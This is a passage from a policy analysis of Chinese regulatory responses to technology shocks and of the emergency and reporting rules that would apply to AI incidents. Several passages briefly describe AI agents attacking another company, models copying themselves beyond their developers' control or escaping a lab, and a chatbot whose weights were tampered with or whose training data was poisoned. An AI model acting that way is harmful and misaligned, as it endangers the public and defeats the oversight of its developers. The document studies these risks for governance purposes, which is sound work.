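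*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the underlying data. It excludes the platforms' own investments, which the guidelines were meant to restrain, so the fall reflects other investors backing off. Average monthly investments per industry fell only from 3.43 to 3.08 where platforms were strong, but rose from 3.84 to 5.18 in other industries. Most of the effect was therefore growth that the industries with strong platforms missed. The two groups had moved in parallel before February 2021, and the effect disappeared when the researchers assigned the guidelines to 41 industries at random, repeating the test 500 times.

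The random tests don't rule out the possibility that other restrictions caused part of the gap in investment. The 41 industries include school tutoring, games, ride-hailing and blockchain, each of which the authorities restricted separately in 2021. The gap opened in February, before those measures, but was widest in July, the month of the Didi review and the tutoring ban. The estimate is probably a fair measure of the whole crackdown's effect on investment, but it probably overstates the effect of the antitrust guidelines alone.

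The platforms themselves appear to have changed their behaviour in response to the crackdown. In December 2021 Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 to 2.3 percent, and in January 2022 ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department. The crackdown also deterred investors and founders whom nobody had ordered to do anything.

### How each measurement can mislead

| Measurement | What it observes | Likely error |
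|---|---|---|
| Play records | Hours per profile, without ages | Hides changes among minors |
| Surveys of minors | What children say they do | Overstates compliance |
| Game companies' figures | Hours on accounts registered to minors | Overstates compliance, because borrowed accounts count as adults |
| Mining-pool data | Where miners appear to be | Overstates compliance, most of all just after a ban |
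| Share prices | What investors expect | Mixes announcements made close together |
| Investment and new firms | Activity in the affected industries | Credits one rule with the effects of several |

Three of the four measures of gaming and mining overstate a restriction's success. The error is probably largest in the first weeks, when people who intend to carry on have the most reason to hide. Officials also tend to announce results early, so the first figures after a restriction deserve the least trust.

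### Licensed companies and everyone else

Tencent, Alibaba and Didi had to comply because officials knew who they were and each had a licence, an app-store listing or a share price to lose. Each could also change what millions of users saw by changing its own software. A few large games companies could therefore bring about much of the reduction in minors' playing time.

A family that lets a child play under a grandmother's identity number faces almost no risk of punishment. The 2021 notice puts duties on game companies, and checking who is holding each phone would cost far more than officials seem willing to spend. Cryptocurrency miners had more to lose, but they could hide, and they earned money every day they stayed connected.

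Small companies fall in between. Zendle and colleagues think the million games in their data probably came from tens of thousands of developers. Regulators can identify each developer but can't summon them all, and many may lack the staff to check ages.

Officials can sometimes reach a scattered group through a shared supplier. Sichuan's utilities cut off power to the mines, which was far quicker than finding every owner and probably caused much of the real decline in mining. The cutoff worked less well on miners who had their own electricity.

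### What this means for downloadable AI models

Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, publish the weights of their models, the files of numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. After an incident involving such a model, officials could probably get its developer, the Chinese download sites and the big cloud companies to withdraw it within days, because these are a small number of known firms, like the large game companies. Most ordinary users reach AI models through an app or a cloud service, so they would lose access.

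Copies people had already downloaded would keep working, and foreign sites would still offer the files to anyone with a VPN. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the model. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so officials could look for them in data centres, as they looked for mines through electricity use. They couldn't find small models this way, because those run on a laptop.

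Bitcoin mining was easier to detect than a small model would be, and roughly half of it survived the ban. Miners had an unusually strong reason to continue, though. A company using a banned model to answer customers' questions could easily switch to another, and most would probably do so rather than risk trouble with regulators. The people who kept the model would mainly be those with a particular use for it, which could include the use that caused the incident.

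Partial compliance is a bigger problem for AI than it was for games. A limit that persuades most children to play less achieves much of its purpose even if a third of them cheat. But if a model can help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, a few remaining copies may be enough for another attack. Officials would also struggle to know how many copies remained. Downloads from Chinese sites would drop to zero as soon as the sites removed the files, but that would not show that people had stopped running the model, just as the zero recorded for Chinese mining in July 2021 did not show that mining had stopped.

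## Emergency plans, reporting deadlines and legal powers for AI incidents

After a serious AI incident, Chinese officials could draw on a general emergency law, a national emergency plan and a rule that makes companies report cybersecurity incidents within hours. These were written for floods, factory fires, epidemics and hacked networks, and barely mention AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Most of what officials have since written specifically about AI emergencies is voluntary guidance for companies.

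### The Emergency Response Law

The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) took effect on 1 November 2024. It covers sudden events that cause or could cause serious social harm, and sorts them into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. AI appears in the law only as a tool for emergency workers. But the law defines sudden events by their harm, whatever the cause, so it would apply if an AI system shut down a power grid.

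The law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It also ranks natural disasters, accidents and public health events as especially major, major, relatively large or ordinary. The State Council or a department it names sets the thresholds.

The county government where an event happens must act at once and report to the level above. If it can't control the harm, a higher government takes over. If an event crosses administrative boundaries, the government over all the affected places handles it. For especially major events, the State Council, under the premier, decides on the response and can set up a national command whose orders have the same force as the State Council's. A failure in an AI service with users in every province would cross boundaries immediately, so Beijing would probably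 take charge early.

After an accident, the government in charge of the response can take control of the source of danger, ban or restrict the use of equipment, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. After a public security event, it can also control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area. These powers seem broad enough for officials to shut down a chatbot, a robotaxi fleet or a data centre without writing a new rule.

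Emergency powers are less suited to a long freeze on an industry. Officials must keep measures proportionate to the danger and, where several would work, choose the one that does the least damage to people's rights. They must also end the measures once the danger is under control, although they can keep whatever is necessary to stop it returning. Officials who wanted to hold back a whole industry for months would have a stronger legal basis if they used permits, as they did with robotaxis.

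A company that causes a relatively large event or worse by failing to take required precautions faces closure, the loss of its permits and a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in especially serious cases. The fine is too small to matter to a large AI company, so the serious penalties are closure and the loss of permits. If ordinary measures can't contain an especially major event, the legislature's Standing Committee or the State Council can declare a state of emergency.

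When an event abroad harms Chinese citizens or their property, the law puts the foreign ministry in charge of the response, together with other departments. It gives officials no special power over similar companies at home.

### The national plan

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005. The plan directs officials, not companies. It includes "artificial intelligence security" in a long list of things that local governments and ministries must monitor. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, but it is weak evidence, because the list includes traffic conditions, animal diseases and food safety as well as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

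AI is missing from a more important list, the one that sets out the types of emergency. Officials would therefore have to treat an AI incident as one of the existing types, and their choice would decide which agency leads:

- The CAC coordinates the response to network, data and information security events.
- The Ministry of Public Security handles major public security events, which include crime and terrorism.
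- The National Health Commission runs the response to health emergencies.
- The Ministry of Emergency Management coordinates industrial accidents and natural disasters.

The CAC would presumably handle a bank hack by an AI agent, and the health commission would be the first to handle an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help. It's less clear who would lead if a model copied itself onto servers its developer didn't control. The CAC seems most likely, because the first visible sign would probably be a network intrusion, but the police and MIIT would also have a claim.

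Two other provisions suit AI better. Officials must immediately report any event that could become major, whatever its current level, and they must decisively raise the response level for extreme events that are unlikely but highly dangerous. Most kinds of AI harm have no agreed thresholds, so a rule that lets officials escalate without one is useful.

Under the plan, the authorities should normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a major event that kills many people or causes wide public concern. After an especially major event, the State Council sends or authorises an investigation team, which must report on the causes and publish its findings under the relevant rules. The Wuhan robotaxi outage, in which nobody was hurt, was almost certainly not an especially major event.

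Ministries write their own plans under the national one. MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents, published on the State Council's website, covers data leaks and data tampering in industry and telecommunications. It uses the same four levels as the national plan.

### Reporting within hours

Since 1 November 2025, the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have required anyone who owns or manages a network in China, or provides services through one, to report any incident ranked "relatively severe" or worse. The table gives the deadlines listed in *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

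| Who runs the network | First report | Onward report of major incidents | Longest time before national authorities know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as power or telecoms | 1 hour, to the sector's regulator and the police | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central government agencies | 2 hours, to their own cybersecurity department | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Everyone else | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | 1 hour | 5 hours |

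Most AI companies probably belong in the last row. The CAC proposed a one-hour limit in its draft but relaxed it to four hours, according to Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. An operator can add details within 72 hours of its first report and must file a summary within 30 days of finishing its response, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by Chinese lawyers. If the operator suspects a crime, it must also tell the police.

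An incident becomes reportable if it passes any one of several thresholds. These are the most relevant to AI services:

- A leak exposes the personal information of at least 1 million people. The next two levels start at 10 million and 100 million.
- Direct economic losses exceed 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Inside Privacy.
- Critical infrastructure fails completely for at least 10 minutes, or loses its main functions for at least 30.
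- Attackers use a company's official website to spread illegal content, which people then share more than 1,000 times or view more than 10,000 times, according to American Legal Blogger's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025).

Companies and the individuals responsible can be fined for late, missing or false reports. The maximum fine for the most serious violations of the Cybersecurity Law is now 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for an individual. Prompt reporting can reduce or remove the penalty.

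These Chinese deadlines are much shorter than foreign deadlines for AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues note that California gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York will allow 72 hours from 2027. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

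However, the Chinese thresholds are mostly based on leaked records, lost money and minutes of downtime. If a chatbot gave a user workable instructions for making a pathogen, the company could probably stay silent without breaking the reporting measures, because no network would have failed and no data would have leaked. The California law addresses this kind of danger.

The reporting deadline also runs only from when the operator learns of the incident. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) puts the limit at four hours from "becoming aware". OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese developer in that position would have faced no deadline as the attacker until it found out, and until then only the victim would have known that it had something to report.

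### TC260's guide for generative AI services

On 15 September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI services and for the departments that respond to incidents. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes that the guide takes its incident categories from a 2023 national standard on cybersecurity incidents. The standard has ten: malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and other incidents.

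No incident category specifically covers an AI system that acts against its operator's instructions. A company could report such a case under "abnormal behaviour" or "everything else", although in a cybersecurity standard "abnormal behaviour" seems to mean irregular access or traffic on a network.

The guide has four levels of severity, with Level 1 the worst. Providers should report incidents at Level 3 or worse immediately and include the rest in routine reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Its four phases resemble those of the Emergency Response Law, except that the last is about learning from the incident instead of rebuilding:

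| Phase | What a provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a plan for each category and level of incident; appoint a response team; train staff and hold drills; keep a list of known risks and a library of keywords; protect data and harden systems against attack |
| Monitoring and early warning | Decide what to watch; analyse the data; set automatic alerts on what users type and what the model answers |
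| Response | Assess the incident and decide its level; start the plan; investigate; deal with the cause; restore the service and test it |
| Review and improvement | Evaluate the response; run simulations; record what staff learned |

### A tampered chatbot

An invented case shows how the guide and the binding rules fit together. A company runs a public chatbot that answers questions about money. On a Sunday night an attacker steals an engineer's password and replaces the model's weights with an altered copy. The altered model behaves normally, except that it recommends a fraudulent lender to anyone who asks about a loan.

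The company has a plan for responding to tampering, a team on call and a clean copy of the model in separate storage. At 10:00 on Monday an automatic alert shows that one lender's name is appearing in hundreds of answers. At 10:30 the team finds that the model file's digital fingerprint doesn't match that of the approved version.

The team now has to classify the incident. It began as a network attack, but it also produced harmful content, and it could become a data security incident if the attacker copied users' conversations. Posts repeating the chatbot's advice have had 15,000 views, above the published threshold of 10,000. That threshold is for attacks on a company's website, but officials would probably treat a chatbot the same way. The team therefore settles on Level 3, which requires an immediate report. The deadline is counted from 10:30, so the team must report to the provincial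 CAC by 14:30.

Meanwhile the team takes the chatbot offline, keeps the altered file and the access logs as evidence, and calls the police. It loads the clean copy, repeats the loan questions that exposed the fraud and reopens the service that evening. If it sent the first report at 13:00 on Monday, it has until 13:00 on Thursday to add what it has learned about the attacker. The summary is due within 30 days after the response ends. In the review, the company decides that replacing a model must require more than a single password.

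This case is easy because a clean copy existed and the company knew when the tampering had happened. If the attacker had added poisoned examples to the training data months earlier, every saved version might have the same flaw. Restoring an old copy would then not fix it, and the company would have to retrain the model or switch to another one. It would also have to work out which other businesses were using the model. The four-hour deadline would still apply, although the company might not understand the problem for weeks.

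### Stop, correct and report

In the tampering case, the company would also have duties under the CAC's 2023 generative AI measures, which are binding. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must act against that user, for example by limiting or ending access, and must keep records and report the violation.

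These duties apply to any public service and have no minimum number of views or victims, so they cover small cases that the incident-reporting measures miss. But Article 14 sets no deadline in hours. It deals with illegal content and illegal use, so it fits a chatbot better than an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding the law's first mention of AI. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Inside Privacy found no mechanism for implementing it, and JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, advises companies that it is a statement of principle and creates no direct duty for most of them. For an AI incident, the law's older requirement that every network operator have a contingency plan probably matters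 more, as do the amendment's higher fines.

### Agents and loss of control

TC260 has also published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document on risks and how to reduce them. The first, in September 2024, mentioned AI escaping human control as an extreme possibility. The second, a year later, added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle, according to Zhang and colleagues. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the second version also recommended technical measures, including kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

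Officials released version 3.0 of the safety framework on 14 September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. In an interview with China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the Beijing law scholar Wen Yuheng said the new version pays closer attention to AI agents and to embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls, because what agents do in software now affects the real world. The new version also calls for tighter management of open-source software and supply chains. Wen explained the update by what agents can now do and didn't mention the possibility that people could lose control of them, so the clearest official language on that danger may still be in version 2.0.

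Version 3.0 isn't mandatory, but Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products. This is plausible because TC260 also writes the tests used on chatbots before release. A company that ignored the recommendations on agents would break no rule today, but after an accident, inspectors looking for a standard could judge the company against them.

### No express power to halt training

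None of these binding texts expressly provides for halting AI model training. Article 14 of the generative AI measures includes further training as a remedy.

| Text | Status | Use after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (2024) | Binding law | Governments can restrict equipment and suspend business activities |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Binding law, but its AI article only states principles | Contingency plans and fines |
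| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding rule for public services | Providers must stop, correct and report illegal content |
| Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Binding rule | Operators must report within one to four hours |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Directs officials, not companies | Assigns lead agencies and tells officials when to escalate |
| TC260 emergency guide (2025) | Guidance | Steps for providers in each phase |
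| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Recommendations on agents, robots and open-source software |

Officials could probably stretch the Emergency Response Law to cover training after an incident had already done damage. If a model had escaped from a laboratory and was attacking hospitals, the government could ban the use of the laboratory's equipment, including its computers, and could treat another training run as a business activity likely to widen the harm. The argument is much weaker when a test only shows that an unfinished model could do something dangerous. The law covers events that "may" cause serious harm, but a worrying test result is hardly the kind of sudden event it was meant for. Officials might not care much about the distinction, given how freely they have used informal instructions, but a company would have better grounds to object.

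China isn't unusual in this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal authority in cases of informational or economic harm, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. If that pattern holds in China, the broad powers in the emergency law would help most with chatbots, which are the easiest systems to switch off.

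The Chinese texts that do mention restricting development are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's further development or release. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised, along with Western companies, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three has published the safety framework it promised.

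### Preparing before a model is released

Zhang and colleagues accept that China has the beginnings of an emergency system, since providers must assess services offered to the public before launch and report incidents afterwards. They argue that the system is weak earlier on, while a company is still developing a model. They compare their aim to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit losses.

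The paper's evidence is mostly about what existing tests leave out. The April 2025 national standard for generative AI services covers 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. A February 2024 draft had told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Voluntary testing doesn't fill the gap. A Concordia AI survey cited in the paper found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't released the results.

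The proposed remedy is to make every leading developer adopt a frontier safety policy. The policy names the dangerous abilities the company will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to specific actions if a model crosses one. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company might promise to guard the weights more closely and withhold the model from the public.

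Regulators could use the existing registration process to require safety policies and tests for dangerous abilities. Companies already have to file documents on their training data and monitoring plans, and the safety policy would be one more. Their models already have to pass content tests, and regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities, perhaps the ones the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The state could set the thresholds itself or, as in California, leave them to the companies. This looks feasible because it needs no new agency and officials already use numerical pass marks for content.

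Zhang and colleagues admit that such policies work only for dangers that tests can measure, and that companies checking themselves may hide problems. Voluntary policies can also weaken under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to write the duty into law.

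A more serious problem is that registration, like the CAC's existing AI rules, doesn't cover models that companies keep for internal use. Under the main proposal, a developer could use a dangerous model for months before any regulator asked for a safety policy, even though the paper's criticism is about the development stage. A company with older products on the market would already have a policy that might cover its next model, but a new laboratory with no public service would have none. The paper's other suggestion, a duty on frontier developers in a future AI law, could cover internal models from the start of training if the legislature didn't copy the generative AI measures' exemption for research and internal use.

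## Explanations of the speed, and what each predicts for AI

Chinese officials have the power to act quickly after an AI incident, but they also had power over payment companies and face scanning for years before they used it. Scholars explain this mixture of delay and haste in different ways, which lead to different expectations about a serious AI incident. Angela Zhang, a law professor who has written about the platform crackdown, attributes it to how slowly information reaches the leadership. In her work on enforcement campaigns, she stresses crises. She also argues that Beijing is deliberately going easy on AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan see rules that grow in small steps.

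### The dynamic pyramid

Angela Zhang describes Chinese regulation as a "dynamic pyramid" with four levels. Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo are at the top, followed by the ministries and local governments, the companies, and finally the public, such as online merchants, delivery workers and consumers. She says the system has three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Her interviews with Hendrix and in Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope*, a podcast, explain how one leads to the next:

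1. While the leaders favour an industry, regulators leave it alone. Officials answer to their superiors, so acting against a favoured industry is a risk to them.
2. Problems build up, but news of them travels upward slowly. Each level can lose or distort the information, and censorship mutes complaints from the public.
3. An event gets the leaders' attention, and they signal that they want tighter control. In 2020 regulators reported Jack Ma's speech to the top leadership.
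4. Agencies rush to show their loyalty and do too much. Companies almost never fight them in public, and the state media join in. After the Didi review began, Chinese media accused the company's president of selling the country's secrets.
5. Investors leave and the economy suffers. The leaders learn of this damage late too, so they change course abruptly.

Zhang says the crackdown on technology companies lasted 18 months, until the government clearly signalled in early 2022 that it was easing. By then Alibaba had lost more than 75 percent of its market value.

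For AI, the pyramid predicts a long period of inaction, followed by a response from many agencies at once that goes further than the incident requires. That response would start soon after the leaders understood the danger, which might be long after the incident. It would probably affect companies that had nothing to do with the incident, and would last until the economic damage was obvious. The reporting deadlines of one to four hours could shorten the initial delay, but not if a company misjudged what had happened or was afraid to report it.

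The platform cases fit this model well. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, Zhang says antitrust officials let the big platforms buy other companies for over a decade with little oversight. The market regulator ignored Alibaba's purchase of Intime for years, then took it up the day after the Ant halt, as the model would predict. There was also economic damage, as investment in industries close to the big platforms fell by more than a fifth relative to other industries.

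The model fits accidents less well. After Fukushima, the State Council stopped approving new reactors but let existing ones run. After the Wuhan robotaxi outage, officials froze new permits, but rival fleets kept carrying passengers and the freeze ended within four months. Neither response seems excessive.

Information sometimes travels quickly. The games regulator began retreating from its 2023 draft rules on spending a day after publishing them, because share prices had visibly fallen. Officials can't hide a stock market crash as they can a complaint. The delay should therefore be longest for harm that outsiders can't see, such as a model misbehaving inside a laboratory.

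The model is also hard to prove wrong, because whether regulators are slow or fast, their speed can be explained by whether the leadership has sent a signal. Outsiders often learn of the signal only from the action that follows it, so the model is better for explaining past cases than for predicting when regulators will act.

### Crises and campaigns

In *Agility Over Stability* (2023), a law journal article about the platform crackdown, Zhang gives crises a larger role. She describes Chinese regulation with the acronym "HAPPY", for a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant companies and a public that has to "yelp" to be heard. Platform regulation lagged because the leaders supported the industry, companies lobbied hard and regulators moved slowly. When a crisis loomed, the leaders mobilised the bureaucracy and the propaganda system for an enforcement campaign.

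This would explain how agencies that normally take months to agree can act together in days. It also implies that sudden events should be the trigger, and the dated cases support that. Officials took their first step 2 days after Didi's listing, 3 after He Jiankui's announcement, 4 after Zao's release, 5 after Fukushima, 10 after Ma's speech, 18 after the Wenzhou crash and at most 29 after the Wuhan outage. The median is 5 days.

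Officials were much slower where a problem built up gradually, as with facial recognition, private tutoring and the 2024 protests against robotaxis.

But officials responded in all seven cases. The 2008 train collision in Shandong and the break-in at Hugging Face led to no comparable restrictions, so the median measures how quickly officials act once they treat an event as a crisis, not how likely they are to do so.

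A campaign also typically includes inspections of the whole industry. Officials ordered these within 5 days of Fukushima, 3 days of the Wenzhou crash and 14 days of the Wuhan outage. After a serious AI incident, this account predicts similar inspections within about two weeks, including at companies whose systems had worked properly.

Campaigns are weaker at making changes last. Zhang doubts that the platform campaign will have lasting effects, because companies keep lobbying and may capture their regulators. Cryptocurrency speculation kept coming back, which gives some support to that doubt. But mining shrank by roughly half, so campaigns can have some lasting effect.

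Regulators can launch a campaign without a crisis. The CAC ran campaigns against AI misuse in 2025 and 2026, and no single event seems to have set off the second. An AI campaign is therefore weak evidence that leaders are alarmed. A sudden halt to approvals would be stronger evidence, because halts in other industries have usually followed a specific shock.

### Rules that grow by small steps

Sheehan's account is about written rules. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he argues that tools such as the algorithm registry, which the CAC reused for generative AI, make each subsequent regulation easier to write. Officials also learned by running the registry. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study, the CAC learned from the early rules which information from companies was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

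Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, describes a similar pattern in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). She calls the Chinese approach "small, fast and targeted". Regulators wait until an application causes a concrete problem, write a rule for that application and build on it when the next problem appears. Her article was published by China Daily, a state newspaper, and it probably makes the process look more orderly than it was. But the sequence she describes is real:

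| Rules on | Took effect | Time since the previous rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | – |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | 10 months |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | 7 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | 25 months |
| AI companions | July 2026 | 10 months |

On this view, officials responding to an AI incident would first enforce existing rules, then add a narrow rule for the kind of product that failed, using the familiar tools of registration, security assessments and labels. They would be very unlikely to write a comprehensive AI law in the weeks after the incident.

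Officials had started on several rules before the shocks that seemed to prompt them, which supports this account. They issued the notice on driver assistance before the Xiaomi crash, and MIIT consulted on a safety standard for self-driving systems before the ministries met about the Wuhan outage.

The scaffolding also seems to save time, at least for some subjects. The CAC took 317 days to turn its deep synthesis draft into a final rule, but only 90 for generative AI and 104 for AI companions. Facial recognition is the exception: the CAC took 583 days even though the registry and the security assessments already existed. Tools designed to control online content evidently didn't help much to regulate cameras in hotels and housing compounds.

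This matters for AI agents and for models that companies use only internally. Zhang Linghan says Chinese rules respond to observable risks, not hypothetical ones. If so, officials will have little to build on when an incident involves a new danger. Sheehan also warned that the CAC's leading position could become less secure as regulation moves beyond online content, its speciality. A new type of incident could then start a dispute over which agency should write the rule.

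The small-steps account can't explain the fastest responses, though, because the Ant halt, the Didi registration ban and the suspension of nuclear approvals needed no new rule. It conflicts less with the crisis account than it seems to, because a crisis can produce a first action within days while the rule follows months or years later, as it did after He Jiankui's announcement.

### Deliberate leniency

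Since early 2024, Angela Zhang has argued more specifically that Chinese AI rules look strict but mostly help the industry. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* uses the idea that laws have "expressive powers", meaning that they can influence people by showing what the state wants, apart from any penalty. The generative AI measures signaled to companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wanted AI to grow, and they instructed ministries to work together on data and computing power. In her view, they did little to protect the public.

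She gives several reasons for Beijing's leniency. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would damage its own interests. American limits on chip exports make Beijing more worried about falling behind. The economy weakened in 2023, and officials had just seen how much harm the platform crackdown did. AI's social harms, such as lost jobs and fraud, had not yet become an immediate threat to political stability. The rules on political content, however, are strict.

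How officials enforced the rules supports her argument. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect, 11 companies received approval to launch their services. More than 40 models had approval by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that by then many companies only had to register with a local CAC office. When she wrote, no Chinese authority had used the AI rules to hold an AI company liable for an infringement. The Beijing Internet Court also granted copyright in an AI-generated image in November 2023, and the judge later said that this would encourage people to use AI.

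The 2025 Carnegie Endowment study explains the same leniency differently, arguing that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels behind. The platform crackdown came in a period of confidence, with growth of 8.4 percent in 2021. ChatGPT then made Chinese AI seem behind just as growth slowed to 3.1 percent in 2022, and the CAC softened its generative AI draft. If this explanation is right, the response to an AI incident would depend partly on when it happened. DeepSeek's success in 2025 made that response harder to predict, because Chinese AI now looked strong while the economry remained weak.

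The study also suggests that officials relaxed because chatbots worried them less than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user, whereas a post can reach millions. On this explanation, officials need not have been trying to help the industry, and they could become strict again if chatbots started spreading the same message to many people at once.

In her June 2024 interview with Hendrix, Zhang repeated the prediction from her book *High Wire* that Chinese AI regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports that she sees a conflict inside the government between internet regulators and the agencies that promote technology, with the promoters ahead so far. A massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability could suddenly reverse this. In her later interview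 with Cognitive Revolution, she said that leaders everywhere needed a disaster before they would act, and hoped it would be contained. The Soviet Union and the United States could agree to limit nuclear weapons because both knew what the weapons did, but nobody yet knows what AI will do.

The leniency account therefore predicts that regulation will stay mild and slow while accidents are small, then change sharply. That change would depend more on a threat to public order than on the number of deaths. She also warns that waiting makes the eventual response more damaging, as she thinks happened with Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

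Events since 2024 only partly support her forecast, and "very lax" is a less accurate description now than it was then. The CAC has banned virtual partners for minors, required labels on AI-generated content and run two campaigns, all without a disaster in China. Shengyi Zhang, an analyst at the consultancy Sinolytics, described a wave of new safety guidelines that the government was increasingly driving (Terzer, 2026, *Shengyi Zhang on AI safety, geopolitical competition*).

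But the final companion rules were softer than the draft in most respects, cities were subsidising OpenClaw while security agencies warned about it, and the CAC's rules still exempt internal models. Angela Zhang seems to be right that Beijing wants AI to grow. She is probably wrong that only something very bad can make it act, since officials froze permits after the Wuhan outage even though nobody was hurt. A very bad event may be necessary for a broad change of policy, but not for a narrow restriction.

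### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make different predictions for three hypothetical incidents. In the first, a fake video of a senior leader sets off riots. In the second, a fault in one company's driverless cars kills 30 people in an afternoon. In the third, a company discovers that a model has copied itself out of an internal test, but nobody outside notices any harm.

| Account | Fake video and riots | Driverless cars kill 30 | Model escapes unnoticed |
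|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pyramid | Many agencies act at once and go too far | The same, with restrictions reaching other AI products | Leaders hear late, perhaps after real damage |
| Crises and campaigns | A campaign against AI video within days | Permits frozen and the whole industry inspected | No visible crisis, so no campaign |
| Small steps | Officials enforce labelling rules, then tighten them | Officials speed up existing drafts on self-driving cars | Officials have few rules to extend, so a new one takes years |
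| Deliberate leniency | A sharp turn to strict control | Restrictions on the operator, with the industry protected | Officials fix it quietly and development continues |

All four explanations predict quick action after the fake video, which would threaten public order, cause visible harm and fall under existing rules. Their predictions differ most for the driverless cars. The Wuhan case supports the crisis account of the first step and the leniency account of how long the restrictions last, though 30 deaths would put far more pressure on officials than a traffic jam did.

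None of these explanations predicts a fast public response to the escaped model. Under the national emergency plan, officials are supposed to escalate unlikely but extremely dangerous events, so they could respond faster than the explanations suggest, but only if the company told them about the escape.

### Beijing's position in autumn 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that he said in the same essay that a Chinese lead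 in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

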